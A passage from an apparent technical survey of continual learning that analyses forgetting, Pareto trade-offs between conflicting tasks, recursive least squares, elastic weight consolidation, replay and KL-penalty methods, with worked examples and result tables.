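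In linear regression, perpendicular tasks cause no forgetting at all. Here the noise makes the training sets overlap slightly, and each new task disturbs the old ones a little. For K tasks with d-dimensional inputs, Taheri and colleagues prove that forgetting on both training and test data vanishes as d grows if, ignoring constants and logarithms,

- each task has about d²K examples,
- the hidden layer has at least d⁸K⁴ units,
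- training on each task stops when the number of steps times the step size is about d².

The required width is far too large to be practical. For three tasks with ten-dimensional inputs, d⁸K⁴ is about 8 billion hidden units. The proof requires this width because a very wide network can learn while its parameters barely move, so it behaves almost like a linear model.

The experiments showed similar trends in much smaller networks. Widening the hidden layer from 100 to 1,000 units reduced forgetting, but widening it to 10,000 made almost no further difference. Training longer on each task increased forgetting of the first. A larger dataset for a later task generally reduced forgetting of the earlier one, including when the network learned to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and then 2s from 3s. The theory explains this for perpendicular tasks, where more examples average out the accidental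 overlap, but more examples would not remove a real overlap between tasks.

Taheri and colleagues also find that a penalty for moving away from the previous parameters does not improve their guarantees. In the limit of infinite width, the penalty has the same effect as a smaller step size. Their analysis does not cover networks whose hidden features change substantially during training, as hidden features usually do in practice.

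## Sequential training when the tasks conflict

If linear regression tasks have a common minimiser, repeated passes of naive training approach one. If the tasks conflict, the learner never settles down. The earlier three tasks that agree only in pairs are enough to show this:

L₁ = (θ₁ − 1)², L₂ = (θ₁ + θ₂)², L₃ = θ₂²

Joint training with equal weights ends at (2/3, −1/3), where each loss is 1/9.

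### The cycle of naive training

Training on a task to convergence still takes the parameters to the nearest point on that task's line of minimisers. With the tasks in the order 1, 2, 3, this gives

| After training on | Parameters | L₁ | L₂ | L₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Task 2 | (½, −½) | ¼ | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| Task 3 | (½, 0) | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | ½ |
| All tasks jointly | (2/3, −1/3) | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/3 |

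Training on task 1 again returns the learner to (1, 0), and the cycle repeats for ever. The learner reaches (1, 0) at the start of its second pass from any starting point, because task 3 sets θ₂ to 0 and task 1 then sets θ₁ to 1.

All three points are Pareto-optimal, because they lie on the edges of the triangle that forms the Pareto set. But none of them minimises a weighted sum of the losses with every weight positive, so joint training would never end at any of them. Training on the tasks in the order 3, 2, 1 gives a different cycle, which goes through (1, 0), (½, −½) and (1, −½).

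Averaging the parameters over the cycle lowers the total loss but does not reach the joint optimum. For the order 1, 2, 3 the average is (2/3, −1/6), with a total loss of about 0.39, which is lower than at any point of the cycle but still above 1/3. A learner that took a tiny gradient step on each task before switching would circle much closer to the joint optimum, but it would have to keep returning to every task, which is close to joint training.

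*Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (2018) reviews what is known about cycles like this one. In the simplest case, two tasks have parallel solution lines, and the learner moves back and forth between a point on each line, with the two points as close together as possible. The cycle therefore minimises the distance between them. Whether cycles between three or more sets also always minimise some function was an open question from the 1960s. Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2011), in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles*, proved that no single function works for every family of closed convex sets. Naive training on three or more conflicting tasks therefore cannot, in general, be interpreted as a search for some other kind of compromise.

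### Strict priority for the earliest tasks

The Ideal Continual Learner, which keeps all the settings that are best for the earlier tasks, does settle on a single setting. After tasks 1 and 2 only (1, −1) is left, so training on task 3 changes nothing and the losses are (0, 0, 1). In the order 1, 3, 2 the learner would end at (1, 0) with losses (0, 1, 0), and in the order 2, 3, 1 at (0, 0) with losses (1, 0, 0). In every order, only the last task has a nonzero loss.

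These endpoints are Pareto-optimal, but each has a total loss of 1, while one naive pass through the tasks in the order 1, 2, 3 ends with a total loss of ½. So when tasks conflict, training that perfectly preserves old solutions can end with a higher total loss than training that makes no attempt to preserve them.

Even a slight conflict can stop this learner completely. Suppose a one-parameter model first learns a task whose average target is 1.9 because of label errors. That task has a single minimiser, so a thousand further tasks with an average target of 2.1 would not move the model from 1.9.

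The learner fails because it stores only the set of minimisers for each old loss, which records where the loss is lowest but not how fast it rises elsewhere. Judging whether a small increase in the loss on task 1 is worth a large decrease on task 3 also requires information about the shape of the old losses.

### Remembering the shape of a loss

Nair and colleagues build their Pareto-minimal-forgetting continual learner on this idea. They define a task's minimal sufficient information as the smallest set of information that determines its loss at every parameter setting, up to a constant. The constant can be ignored because it doesn't change where a weighted sum of the losses is lowest. For a complicated loss, the minimal sufficient information may be the whole dataset.

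It is much simpler for linear regression. If the rows of Xₜ are the inputs of task t and yₜ holds its targets, expanding the squared error gives

Lₜ(θ) = θᵀMₜθ − 2mₜᵀθ + constant, where Mₜ = XₜᵀXₜ/nₜ and mₜ = Xₜᵀyₜ/nₜ

The matrix Mₜ describes the curvature of the loss, and together with the vector mₜ it determines the loss, however many examples the task has. No smaller summary is enough, because two quadratic functions that differ only by a constant must have the same M and the same m. If the inputs span r independent directions in a model with d parameters, the pair contains dr − r(r − 3)/2 independent numbers. Nair and colleagues store the pair in an equivalent form, using the singular value decomposition of Xₜ.

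The losses are quadratic, so their sum is too, and the learner can merge all the old tasks into a single curvature matrix A. With weights proportional to the dataset sizes, the learner handles task k as follows.

1. Compute Mₖ and mₖ from the new data.
2. Add the new curvature to the old: Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ + nₖMₖ, starting from A₀ = 0.
3. Solve AₖΔ = nₖ(mₖ − Mₖθₖ₋₁) for the move Δ.
4. Set θₖ = θₖ₋₁ + Δ, keep Aₖ and θₖ, and discard the data.

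(The paper divides both sides of the equation by the total number of examples, which does not change Δ.) The right-hand side in step 3 points downhill on the new task's loss. Solving with Aₖ then makes the move short in directions where the losses rise steeply and long where they are nearly flat.

The proof that this reproduces joint training is by induction. Suppose θₖ₋₁ minimises the pooled loss on the first k − 1 tasks. Setting the slope of that loss to zero gives Aₖ₋₁θₖ₋₁ = bₖ₋₁, where bₖ₋₁ is the sum of nₜmₜ over those tasks. The minimiser for k tasks must satisfy

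(Aₖ₋₁ + nₖMₖ)θₖ = bₖ₋₁ + nₖmₖ

Subtracting Aₖθₖ₋₁ from both sides cancels bₖ₋₁ and leaves the equation in step 3. Task order does not affect the result, because A and b are sums. If the pooled loss has several minimisers, however, the order may affect which one the learner reaches.

On the three tasks, starting from (0, 0) with one example per task, the method goes through these steps:

| New task | Curvature A | Move Δ | New parameters |
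|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | [[2, 1], [1, 1]] | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 3 | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | (−1/3, 2/3) | (2/3, −1/3) |

For task 3, the right-hand side is (0, 1), so the equations are 2Δ₁ + Δ₂ = 0 and Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ = 1. The learner raises θ₂ to help task 3 and lowers θ₁ to reduce the damage to task 2. It reaches the joint optimum in a single pass. In the order 3, 2, 1, it would stay at (0, 0) for the first two tasks and then move to (2/3, −1/3).

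Other positive weights work too, as long as the learner knows them when each task arrives. But merging the tasks fixes their relative weights. If someone later wants to double task 1's weight, the learner can't separate that task's curvature from the rest of A. Keeping every Mₜ and mₜ separately would allow the weights to be changed later, and would let a linear model reach any point that joint training could reach, but memory would grow with the number of tasks.

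### Recursive least squares

Nair and colleagues note that, with weights proportional to dataset size, this recursion is a form of recursive least squares, which they trace to a 1950 paper by Plackett. Peng and Vidal trace the idea back to Gauss. The new parts are the interpretation in terms of Pareto optimality and the account of what a learner has to store.

Engineers often add a "forgetting factor" β to recursive least squares, so that the i-th task has weight 1/βⁱ. Values below 1 favour recent tasks and values above 1 favour old ones. Peng and Vidal illustrate it with two one-example tasks, one with input 2 and target 4 and the other with input 1 and target 1. The best parameters for the tasks alone are 2 and 1, and the method ends at

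θ = (8β + 1)/(4β + 1)

With β = 1 this is 1.8, which is closer to the first task's solution because that task's larger input gives its loss more curvature. With β = 0.1 it is about 1.29, and with β = 10 about 1.98. Varying β from 0 to infinity covers the whole interval between the two minimisers, so in this example the forgetting factor determines the point on the Pareto front.

Peng and Vidal warn that if the tasks' solutions are far apart, the average may solve none of the tasks well. Joint training has the same weakness. They describe the Kalman filter as a way round it, because the filter allows each task its own solution. It assumes that each solution is a linear function of the one before, plus noise. With a second, backward calculation, it can use new data to improve the estimates for old tasks. But it no longer gives one parameter setting for all the tasks, and the relationship between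 their solutions must be known or learned.

The summary can also be a set of examples. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that in linear regression, a set of weighted memory vectors can recover the joint loss exactly. The vectors need to reproduce the curvature of all the past data. This works because the curvature of a quadratic loss is the same at every parameter setting, unlike that of the logistic loss.

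### Label noise

Remembering curvature is useful even if the tasks only conflict because of errors in their labels. Take a one-parameter model and a series of tasks with the same correct output, but suppose label errors shift each task's average target yₖ by an independent random amount with variance σ². Every task then has a slightly different minimiser. The methods described so far give these expected squared errors in θ:

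| Method | Parameter after k tasks | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Naive training | yₖ | σ² |
| Keeping only the earlier tasks' solutions | y₁ | σ² |
| Fixed penalty λ(θ − θₖ₋₁)² | a moving average | about σ²/(1 + 2λ) for large k |
| Recursive least squares | the mean of y₁, …, yₖ | σ²/k |

After 100 tasks, recursive least squares has an error 100 times smaller than naive training. A penalty can do equally well here if its weight λ grows with each task, with λ = k − 1 on task k. With more parameters, a single weight is not enough, and the penalty has to be (θ − θₖ₋₁)ᵀAₖ₋₁(θ − θₖ₋₁), which makes the method recursive least squares again.

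Research on noisy tasks has mostly studied simpler penalties. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) describes their main drawback as "intransigence": a model held close to its old parameters may fail to learn the new task. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) proves lower bounds on the errors of two common methods in linear regression. One fits each task with the smallest possible change to the parameters, and the other adds the ridge penalty shown in the third row of the table. Levinstein and colleagues review an earlier analysis that finds a trade-off between a penalty's memory use and its performance, for two tasks and under restrictions on the data.

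### The cost of an exact summary

The matrix A has d² entries, however many tasks there are. For a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ numbers, or about four million terabytes at four bytes each. Because A is symmetric, the learner could store only half of it, but that would still take about two million terabytes.

No method can store much less than A and b and still match joint training for every possible next task. Suppose two histories left the learner with the same stored information but different values of A or b. After a further task with curvature M and vector m, the joint optimum would be (A + M)⁻¹(b + m), which would differ between the two histories for some choices of M and m. The learner would give the same answer for both, so it would be wrong for at least one. When the data span all d directions, A and b together contain d(d + 3)/2 independent numbers.

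For small datasets, keeping the examples takes less memory. Nair and colleagues therefore store a separate summary of each task until the number of independent directions, summed over the tasks, reaches d, and then merge the summaries. In linear regression, conflict becomes hard to avoid at roughly the same point, since tasks with linearly independent inputs always have a common minimiser.

Peng and Vidal describe two ways to use recursive least squares with deep networks at lower cost.

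- Treating each layer separately means storing one smaller matrix per layer. For L layers of equal size, this cuts the memory by a factor of L, but it ignores how the layers interact. It is not mathematically clear how much such a learner forgets.
- Training only a linear classifier on the outputs of a fixed, pretrained network makes d the number of output features. With 1,000 features, A has a million entries. The features are often nearly redundant, however, which can magnify rounding errors.

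Nair and colleagues also extend their method to any model that is linear in its parameters, and approximately to a two-layer network whose parameters barely change during training.

### Classification and the quadratic upper bound

Classification losses are not quadratic, so M and m no longer describe them exactly. Nair and colleagues replace each loss with a quadratic function that touches it at its minimiser θₜᵐⁱⁿ and is never below it:

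Lₜ(θ) ≤ Lₜ(θₜᵐⁱⁿ) + ½(θ − θₜᵐⁱⁿ)ᵀHₜ(θ − θₜᵐⁱⁿ)

For a linear classifier with two classes, such a bound is easy to find. If the model gives example i a probability pᵢ of belonging to class 1, the example's contribution to the curvature is proportional to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is never more than ¼. The matrix Hₜ = XₜᵀXₜ/(4nₜ) is therefore an upper bound on the curvature at every setting of the weights. Böhning derived a similar bound for more than two classes.

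The learner then trains on each new task alone to find its minimiser and applies the same recursion to the quadratic bounds, ending at the minimiser of their weighted sum. The excess loss on each task is at most the quadratic term in that task's bound. The solution is Pareto-optimal for the bounds but may not be for the true losses.

For example, take a classifier with one parameter, θ, and the same input in every example, so it can only learn how common class 1 is. In task 1, 90% of the examples belong to class 1, and in task 2, 50% do. The minimisers are θ = ln 9 for task 1 and θ = 0 for task 2. The bounds have equal curvature, so with equal weights the method ends halfway between the minimisers, where the model's probability for class 1 is 75%. Joint training would give 70%. The true curvature at task 1's minimiser is 0.09, not 0.25, so the bound overstates how much a small change in θ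 would increase task 1's loss. Both results are Pareto-optimal, because with one parameter every point between the minimisers is, but they are different trade-offs between the tasks.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, is similar to this method but needs only d numbers, one per parameter, instead of d². During training on a new task, it adds a penalty for moving each parameter away from its old value. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* describes the penalty as weighted by the diagonal of the old model's curvature matrix. In practice, the method estimates this diagonal from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to each parameter.

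A diagonal records how much it costs to change each parameter alone, but not whether changing two together would be cheaper. On the three tasks, the method learns the first two perfectly and reaches (1, −1). There the full curvature matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and its diagonal is (2, 1). The method then minimises

2(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ + 1)² + θ₂²

and ends at (1, −½), with losses (0, ¼, ¼) and a total of ½. The exact method also lowered θ₁ to protect task 2, but the diagonal penalty gives no reason to do so. Making the penalty stronger or weaker does not help, since θ₁ stays at 1 and no point with θ₁ = 1 has a total loss below ½.

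The result also depends on the order of the tasks. Tasks 3 and 1 each involve only one parameter, so the diagonal describes them exactly. If the method learns them first and task 2 last, it reaches the joint optimum.

Nair and colleagues also suggest a diagonal Fisher estimate for large networks, to reduce the memory from d² to d. Their guarantee would then usually no longer hold. For example, the diagonal of task 2's curvature matrix is (1, 1), so under the diagonal approximation, raising both parameters by 1 from a minimiser increases the loss by 2. The true increase is 4, so the approximation is no longer an upper bound.

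### Experiments with conflicting tasks

Nair and colleagues tested the exact method on ten synthetic linear regression tasks. The inputs were random, and the true parameters shifted by a small random amount from one task to the next, so each task had a different solution. They compared it with four other methods and averaged the results over ten trials:

- naive training,
- experience replay,
- dark experience replay, which also stores the model's old outputs and penalises departures from them,
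- synaptic intelligence, which estimates during training how important each parameter is and penalises changes to the important ones.

From the third task onwards, the new method clearly had the lowest error over all the data seen so far. Its parameters converged to the joint solution, while those of the other methods levelled off at other values. It used about as much memory as the replay methods.

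This is mainly a check that the program works, because the mathematics guarantees that the method matches joint training on quadratic losses. The comparison omits elastic weight consolidation, the best-known method based on the same idea, so it does not measure how much using the full matrix improves on using only its diagonal. The new method also had the lowest error on the current task, which is surprising because no method can beat a naive learner that has converged on that task's training data. Either the errors were measured on new data, where pooling similar tasks can help, or the naive learner had not converged.

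Their second experiment trained a linear classifier on images of handwritten digits. It learned the digits in five pairs, starting with 0 and 1, but always had to choose among all ten. The table gives averages over ten runs after training on the last pair.

| Method | Accuracy over all five tasks | Average forgetting (fall in accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues' method | 85.9% | 0.06 |
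| Experience replay | 71.7% | 0.32 |
| Dark experience replay | 48.0% | 0.62 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 20.0% | 0.98 |
| Naive training | 19.6% | 0.98 |

The method traded some accuracy on the newest pair, as it was designed to do, scoring 78.5% against more than 95% for each of the other methods. But it also had more resources. It trained on each task until it converged, while the others had one pass through the data. It also used 23.6 MB of memory, enough to store nearly 8,000 examples, while each replay buffer used 1.5 MB to store 500. Nair and colleagues say they did not tune all the methods exhaustively.

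This experiment also measured how much the quadratic bound increased the loss. The sequential learner matched the minimiser of the combined bounds almost exactly, so the recursion itself added no noticeable error. The true loss at that minimiser was 0.66, compared with 0.27 for the best joint classifier. Replacing the losses with their bounds therefore led to a much higher loss than joint training, even for a linear classifier.

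### When optimal continual learning needs perfect memory

Arbitrary losses may have no compact summary. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) study this general case in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*. Their learner carries forward its parameters and can also carry forward any other information. A parameter setting is acceptable for a task if it meets a given criterion, such as a loss of at most ε. The learner is optimal if, after every task in every possible sequence, its parameters are acceptable for all the tasks so far.

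This standard is pass-or-fail, so it does not weigh one task against another. On the three conflicting tasks, no setting passes if ε is below 1/9, and only the joint optimum passes if ε is exactly 1/9. An optimal learner can exist only if ε is large enough for the tasks' acceptable sets to overlap.

Under their memory theorem, an optimal learner must be able to reconstruct every setting that is still acceptable, except that one representative is enough for each group of settings that no possible task could distinguish. The theorem mainly assumes that the possible tasks are varied enough for some finite sequence of them to rule out all but one such group. If the learner had lost track of a setting, future tasks could make that setting the only remaining solution, and the learner would miss it. Two technical conditions require that the reconstructed set contain only acceptable settings and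 never grow.

Peng and colleagues make much the same argument for the Ideal Continual Learner. In linear regression, one solution and the free directions are enough for "perfect memory" in this sense, so the learner doesn't have to store all the data. The memory that the theorem requires is harder to achieve for neural networks, whose acceptable sets can have very complicated shapes.

Knoblauch and colleagues think their result explains why replay has often worked better than penalties such as elastic weight consolidation. Stored examples approximate the old tasks without assuming that the losses on those tasks have a particular shape. But the theorem is about perfect learners and doesn't rank imperfect ones, so it supports this explanation without proving it.

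They also prove that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP. A learner that always finds a setting acceptable for all tasks could also decide whether the set of settings acceptable for the old tasks overlaps with the set acceptable for the new one. Deciding this is NP-hard if the sets can be arbitrary polytopes (shapes with flat sides) or tropical hypersurfaces (shapes made up of the points where several linear functions tie for the maximum).

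It is doubtful that the polytope case is computationally hard. The illustration is a linear model that must predict every target to within ε, which gives two linear inequalities per training example. Deciding whether these inequalities have a solution is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. Listing all the corners of an intersection of polytopes can be NP-hard, but a learner needs only one point in the intersection.

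Where the problem is hard, a joint learner with the same pass-or-fail standard would face the same difficulty, because it would have to find a point in the same intersection. The hardness result therefore does not explain why sequential training does worse than joint training, but the memory result might.

Peng and colleagues point out that assuming a common minimiser avoids this source of hardness, because there is then no need to decide whether the sets overlap. The minimiser can still be hard to find when the losses are not convex. Quadratic losses also avoid the problem, because a joint optimum solves a system of linear equations whether or not the tasks conflict.

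### Memory bounds for tasks with a common solution

A common solution does not always make the memory small. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, prove a lower bound for classification tasks that a single rule in a known class fits perfectly. The learner sees k tasks once each, in order, and may draw as many examples as it likes from the current one. At the end it must have an error of at most ε on every task, with high probability. For some classes of rules it needs at least about

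kdb/ε bits of memory

where d is now the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible it is, and b is the number of bits in one example. This is roughly what it would take to store enough examples of every task to learn each one from scratch. The rule that fits all the tasks takes only about db bits to write down, so the memory is for finding the rule, not for storing it.

The proof uses a sequence in which each of the first k tasks gives the learner a few items, all labelled positive. One last task then gives it many negative items that resemble those of a single earlier task, and the learner has to distinguish them from that task's positive items. Nothing in the early tasks indicates which one will matter, so the learner must either store something about all of them or store a great deal about the negative items.

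This is consistent with the fixed memory of recursive least squares. The bound implies only that some classes of rules are difficult. Squared errors in a linear model are unusual because their sum can be described by a fixed number of values, however many errors are added.

Repeated passes over the tasks can greatly reduce the memory needed. With c passes, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about (k/ε)^(2/c) · db bits, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on c. For 1,000 tasks and an error of 1%, the single-pass bound is 100,000 times db, while with ten passes the corresponding factor is 10. The algorithm is based on boosting, which trains several models in turn, each focused on the errors of the earlier ones, and combines their answers.

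The combined model usually lies outside the original class of rules. Chen and colleagues prove that a learner that must end with a single rule from the class still needs about kdb/(c³ε) bits in the worst case if it makes c passes. With ten passes, that is only about 1,000 times less than the single-pass bound. A learner that must end with one parameter setting from a fixed model is similarly restricted, so for some problems repeated passes will save it much less memory than they would save a learner that can combine several models.

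## Trade-offs between old and new tasks in deep networks

Linear regression needs only a matrix and a vector to record every old loss exactly, but a deep network has no such compact record. Methods for deep networks therefore estimate the old losses from stored examples, generated examples or a rough measure of curvature. How a method uses its estimate determines the trade-off it reaches between old and new tasks, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

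### Estimating the old losses

In *Normative Loss Landscape Navigation*, Aguilar, Herbozo Contreras and colleagues (2026) estimate the diagonal of the curvature matrix from 500 stored examples at the end of each task. Because the diagonal misses interactions between parameters, they also record how much each parameter's movement helped lower the loss during earlier tasks. Training then divides each parameter's gradient by the sum of these two quantities and a small constant, so parameters that mattered to old tasks change slowly.

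Dividing gradients by positive numbers does not change where they are zero, whereas the penalty in elastic weight consolidation changes where the total loss is lowest. Aguilar and colleagues train on new examples mixed with stored ones, so at convergence the mixture would determine the possible endpoints, and the division would affect only which one the learner reached.

Replay uses the old examples themselves as the record. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, work out what this amounts to near the starting point. If the model has converged on its old data and predicts them well, the old loss has no slope there, and changing the parameters by Δ raises it by about

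½ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the full Fisher information matrix, not just the diagonal that elastic weight consolidation keeps. Replay responds to the whole matrix without storing it, as far as the replayed examples represent the old data.

### The replay share as a weight

Suppose a fraction r of every training batch consists of old examples. The average loss over many batches is

(1 − r) L_new(θ) + r L_old(θ)

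so choosing a replay share means choosing the weights in a weighted sum. The old data get r/(1 − r) times the weight of the new data, which is 1/9 for a 10% share and 1 for a 50% share. For the parabolas L_old = θ² and L_new = (θ − 2)², training to convergence ends at θ = 2(1 − r). A 10% share gives losses of 3.24 on the old task and 0.04 on the new one, while a 50% share gives a loss of 1 on each.

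Thede and colleagues compare these weights with those of pooled data. They took Nvidia's Nemotron-12B language model, pretrained on about 20 trillion tokens, and trained it further on about 5 billion. Pooling everything would give the old data about 4,000 times the weight of the new data. A 10% replay share gives the old data only a ninth of the weight of the new, a ratio about 36,000 times smaller. Replay at the usual shares is therefore a poor imitation of pooled joint training, because it optimises for a trade-off that favours the new data far more.

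The formula assumes that training converges and that the replayed examples represent the old data. If the number of steps is fixed, a higher replay share means less training on the new data, so the new loss may be high simply because the model has seen too little of it. If only a few old examples are stored, the network can memorise them while getting worse on the rest of the old data.

### Limits on the old losses

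Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, use limits instead of weights. Their method stores some examples of each old task and aims to

minimise L_new(θ) subject to L̂ₖ(θ) ≤ L̂ₖ(θ_start) for every old task k

where L̂ₖ is the loss on the stored examples of task k, and θ_start is the parameter setting before training on the new task. This is the ε-constraint method, with each limit set to the old task's loss at the start.

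In practice, the method checks whether the new task's gradient has a negative inner product with any old task's gradient. If so, it replaces the new task's gradient with the closest vector whose inner product with every old task's gradient is non-negative. With one old task, PCGrad would make the same correction, but it would also adjust the old task's gradient and add it to the update.

Because the test considers only slopes, the trade-off can depend on the step size. Suppose a learner has finished the old task at θ = 0 on the parabolas. The old gradient is zero there, so any step passes the test. A step size of 0.25 takes the learner to θ = 1, where the gradients oppose each other and it has to stop, while with a step size of 0.01 it stops at θ = 0.04, having learned almost nothing. The exact constraint would have kept it at 0. A large network can usually move in other directions, but under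 this rule the user still cannot accept a small rise in an old loss for a large gain on the new task.

### Steps that harm no task

Multiple-gradient methods look for a step that lowers every loss, or at least raises none. An early use in continual learning was POCL (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used Pareto optimisation to model how the old tasks relate to one another. Elastic multi-gradient descent, by Lyu and colleagues, gives each task a factor that depends on how its gradient's size has changed and how similar it is to the others. It also edits the pixels of stored images to reduce their conflict with the new tasks.

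Lyu and colleagues prove that their method converges to a Pareto-critical point, but a model that has converged on its old task is already at one. In practice, the model leaves that point because small batches give noisy gradients and training rarely reaches an exact minimum. The final balance between the old and new tasks therefore depends partly on this noise and on where training on the old task stopped.

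### Pareto Continual Learning

In *Pareto Continual Learning*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let the trade-off between old and new tasks vary. They first ran a preliminary experiment, training an image network, ResNet-18, on five tasks in turn. At each stage they tried several weights for the replay loss and kept the model with the highest average test accuracy. The best weight changed from stage to stage. But this procedure needs many training runs and uses test data to choose the weight, so they designed a single network to cover all the loss weights.

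Their method has two objectives, the loss on replayed examples and the loss on new ones. A preference vector α = (α₁, α₂) gives the weight on each. A small second network takes α as its input and produces the parameters of the classifier's last layer, while the earlier layers are the same for every α. Training minimises the average of

α₁L_replay(θ, α) + α₂L_new(θ, α)

over randomly drawn preferences, with five draws per batch. At test time the network tries 20 random preferences on each image and keeps the most confident prediction, which is the one whose class probabilities have the lowest entropy.

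The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten, and TinyImageNet, split into ten tasks of 20. The network was not given the task label of test images. Online training made one pass through the data, and offline training made five. Lai and colleagues compared their method with naive training and 13 continual learning methods. The table shows some of the final accuracies, averaged over all tasks and five runs, with online results listed first. ER-OBC is a replay method with a bias correction, and VR-MCL is a meta-learning method.

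| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 18.3%, 19.3% | 5.7%, 8.5% | 4.0%, 6.9% |
| Gradient episodic memory | 19.8%, 24.5% | 9.9%, 11.5% | 6.9%, 9.3% |
| Plain replay | 33.1%, 64.1% | 15.1%, 22.2% | 14.2%, 26.0% |
| ER-OBC | 54.6%, 65.9% | 17.3%, 30.2% | 19.9%, 27.7% |
| VR-MCL | 58.4%, 68.1% | 22.3%, 30.1% | 20.6%, 28.0% |
| Pareto Continual Learning | 60.0%, 69.6% | 24.5%, 28.8% | 23.1%, 28.3% |

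Pareto Continual Learning came first in every setting except offline CIFAR-100, where ER-OBC and VR-MCL both beat it. Some of its leads are small. The paper's text reports relative gains over VR-MCL of 6.6% on online CIFAR-10 and 24.2% on online CIFAR-100, but the gains calculated from the accuracies in its table are only 2.6% and 9.6%.

The method is fairly fast. Training on CIFAR-10 took 225 seconds, compared with 79 for plain replay and 1,074 for VR-MCL. Three passes through the data raised plain replay's accuracy only to 46.3% and took 289 seconds. Lai and colleagues also applied two standard multi-objective methods to the same pair of losses. Multiple-gradient descent reached 52.3% on online CIFAR-10, and Tchebycheff scalarisation reached 46.7%.

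It is less clear that the gains come from finding better trade-offs. The network chooses a preference separately for each image, so its final accuracy does not correspond to any single trade-off. It can use a classifier that favours old tasks for one image and one that favours the new task for the next. Lai and colleagues found that choosing a preference for each image improved on a fixed preference of (0.5, 0.5), although the fixed version was still competitive with other methods. The main comparison also leaves out plain replay tested over a range of fixed weights, which is an obvious baseline.

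### One objective for the old tasks, or one for each

Pareto Continual Learning combines all the old tasks into one replay loss. This leaves two objectives however many tasks arrive, but it fixes the old tasks' weights relative to each other.

The three tasks that agree only in pairs show what this leaves out. Their Pareto front is the surface √L₁ + √L₂ + √L₃ = 1. If tasks 1 and 2 are old and we average their losses into L_old, the best choice for any given L₃ is to make L₁ and L₂ equal, and the front becomes the curve

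2√L_old + √L₃ = 1

The losses (¼, 0, ¼) are on the three-task front but not on this curve, because (1/16, 1/16, ¼) has a lower average on the old tasks. Someone who cared much more about task 2 than task 1 might still prefer (¼, 0, ¼). In general, every setting that is Pareto-optimal for the average old loss and the new loss is also Pareto-optimal for the separate tasks, but the converse fails for many settings.

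A-GEM, a variant of gradient episodic memory that needs less computation, replaces the separate limits on each old task's loss with one limit on their average. In Lai and colleagues' results, A-GEM had lower final accuracy than the original method in all six comparisons. This fits the idea that averaging protects individual tasks less well, but the evidence is weak because both methods performed almost the same as naive training.

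### Self-generated replay in language models

The same two-objective problem arises with language models, but developers seldom publish the pretraining data needed to compute the old loss. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) minimises the loss on the new task together with the loss on artificial data used in place of the unavailable pretraining data.

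A simpler source of stand-in data is the model itself. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before each new task and sample text from it, with no prompt except a marker for the start of a text. They then minimise

L_new(θ) + λ · D(p_old ‖ p_θ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token predictions on the sampled text. It is zero if the predictions agree and grows as they move apart. Replaying generated examples eliminated forgetting in their small model that learned four digit tasks in turn.

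They also pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then trained it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty gave the least forgetting, and worked equally well on real and self-generated text. LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, learned less mathematics and forgot more than ordinary training.

Their largest test fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks, both with self-generated text and with an open corpus. Ordinary next-token training on the open corpus caused more forgetting than no replay. One likely reason is that next-token training pulls the model towards that corpus, whereas the KL penalty is lowest at the old model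 whatever text it uses. Where the old model was wrong, the penalty also discourages improvements.

Marek and colleagues also found that lower learning rates reduced forgetting but needed proportionally more steps to learn the new task. With replay, a model could learn quickly at a high learning rate and still forget little. They argue that learning new tasks and retaining old ones need not conflict if the loss includes old data and the model has spare capacity.

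### Approximate replay for low-rank fine-tuning

In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) replayed public web text in place of the unknown pretraining data. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks, with 1,000 training examples each. In some runs, they also applied a KL penalty to the new task's examples.

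The table shows averages over four model sizes, five tasks and seven random seeds. Forgetting is the fall in the average score on six general benchmarks. The gain on the new task is the rise in a score that measures how closely the model's answers match the reference answers.

| Web texts per new example | KL weight | Forgetting | Gain on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
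| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

On these averages, replay with a weak penalty dominates plain LoRA, so most of the forgetting under plain LoRA was avoidable. There is still a trade-off between the weak penalty and the stronger one, which removed the last 2.8 points of forgetting but reduced the gain on the new task by 1.1 points.

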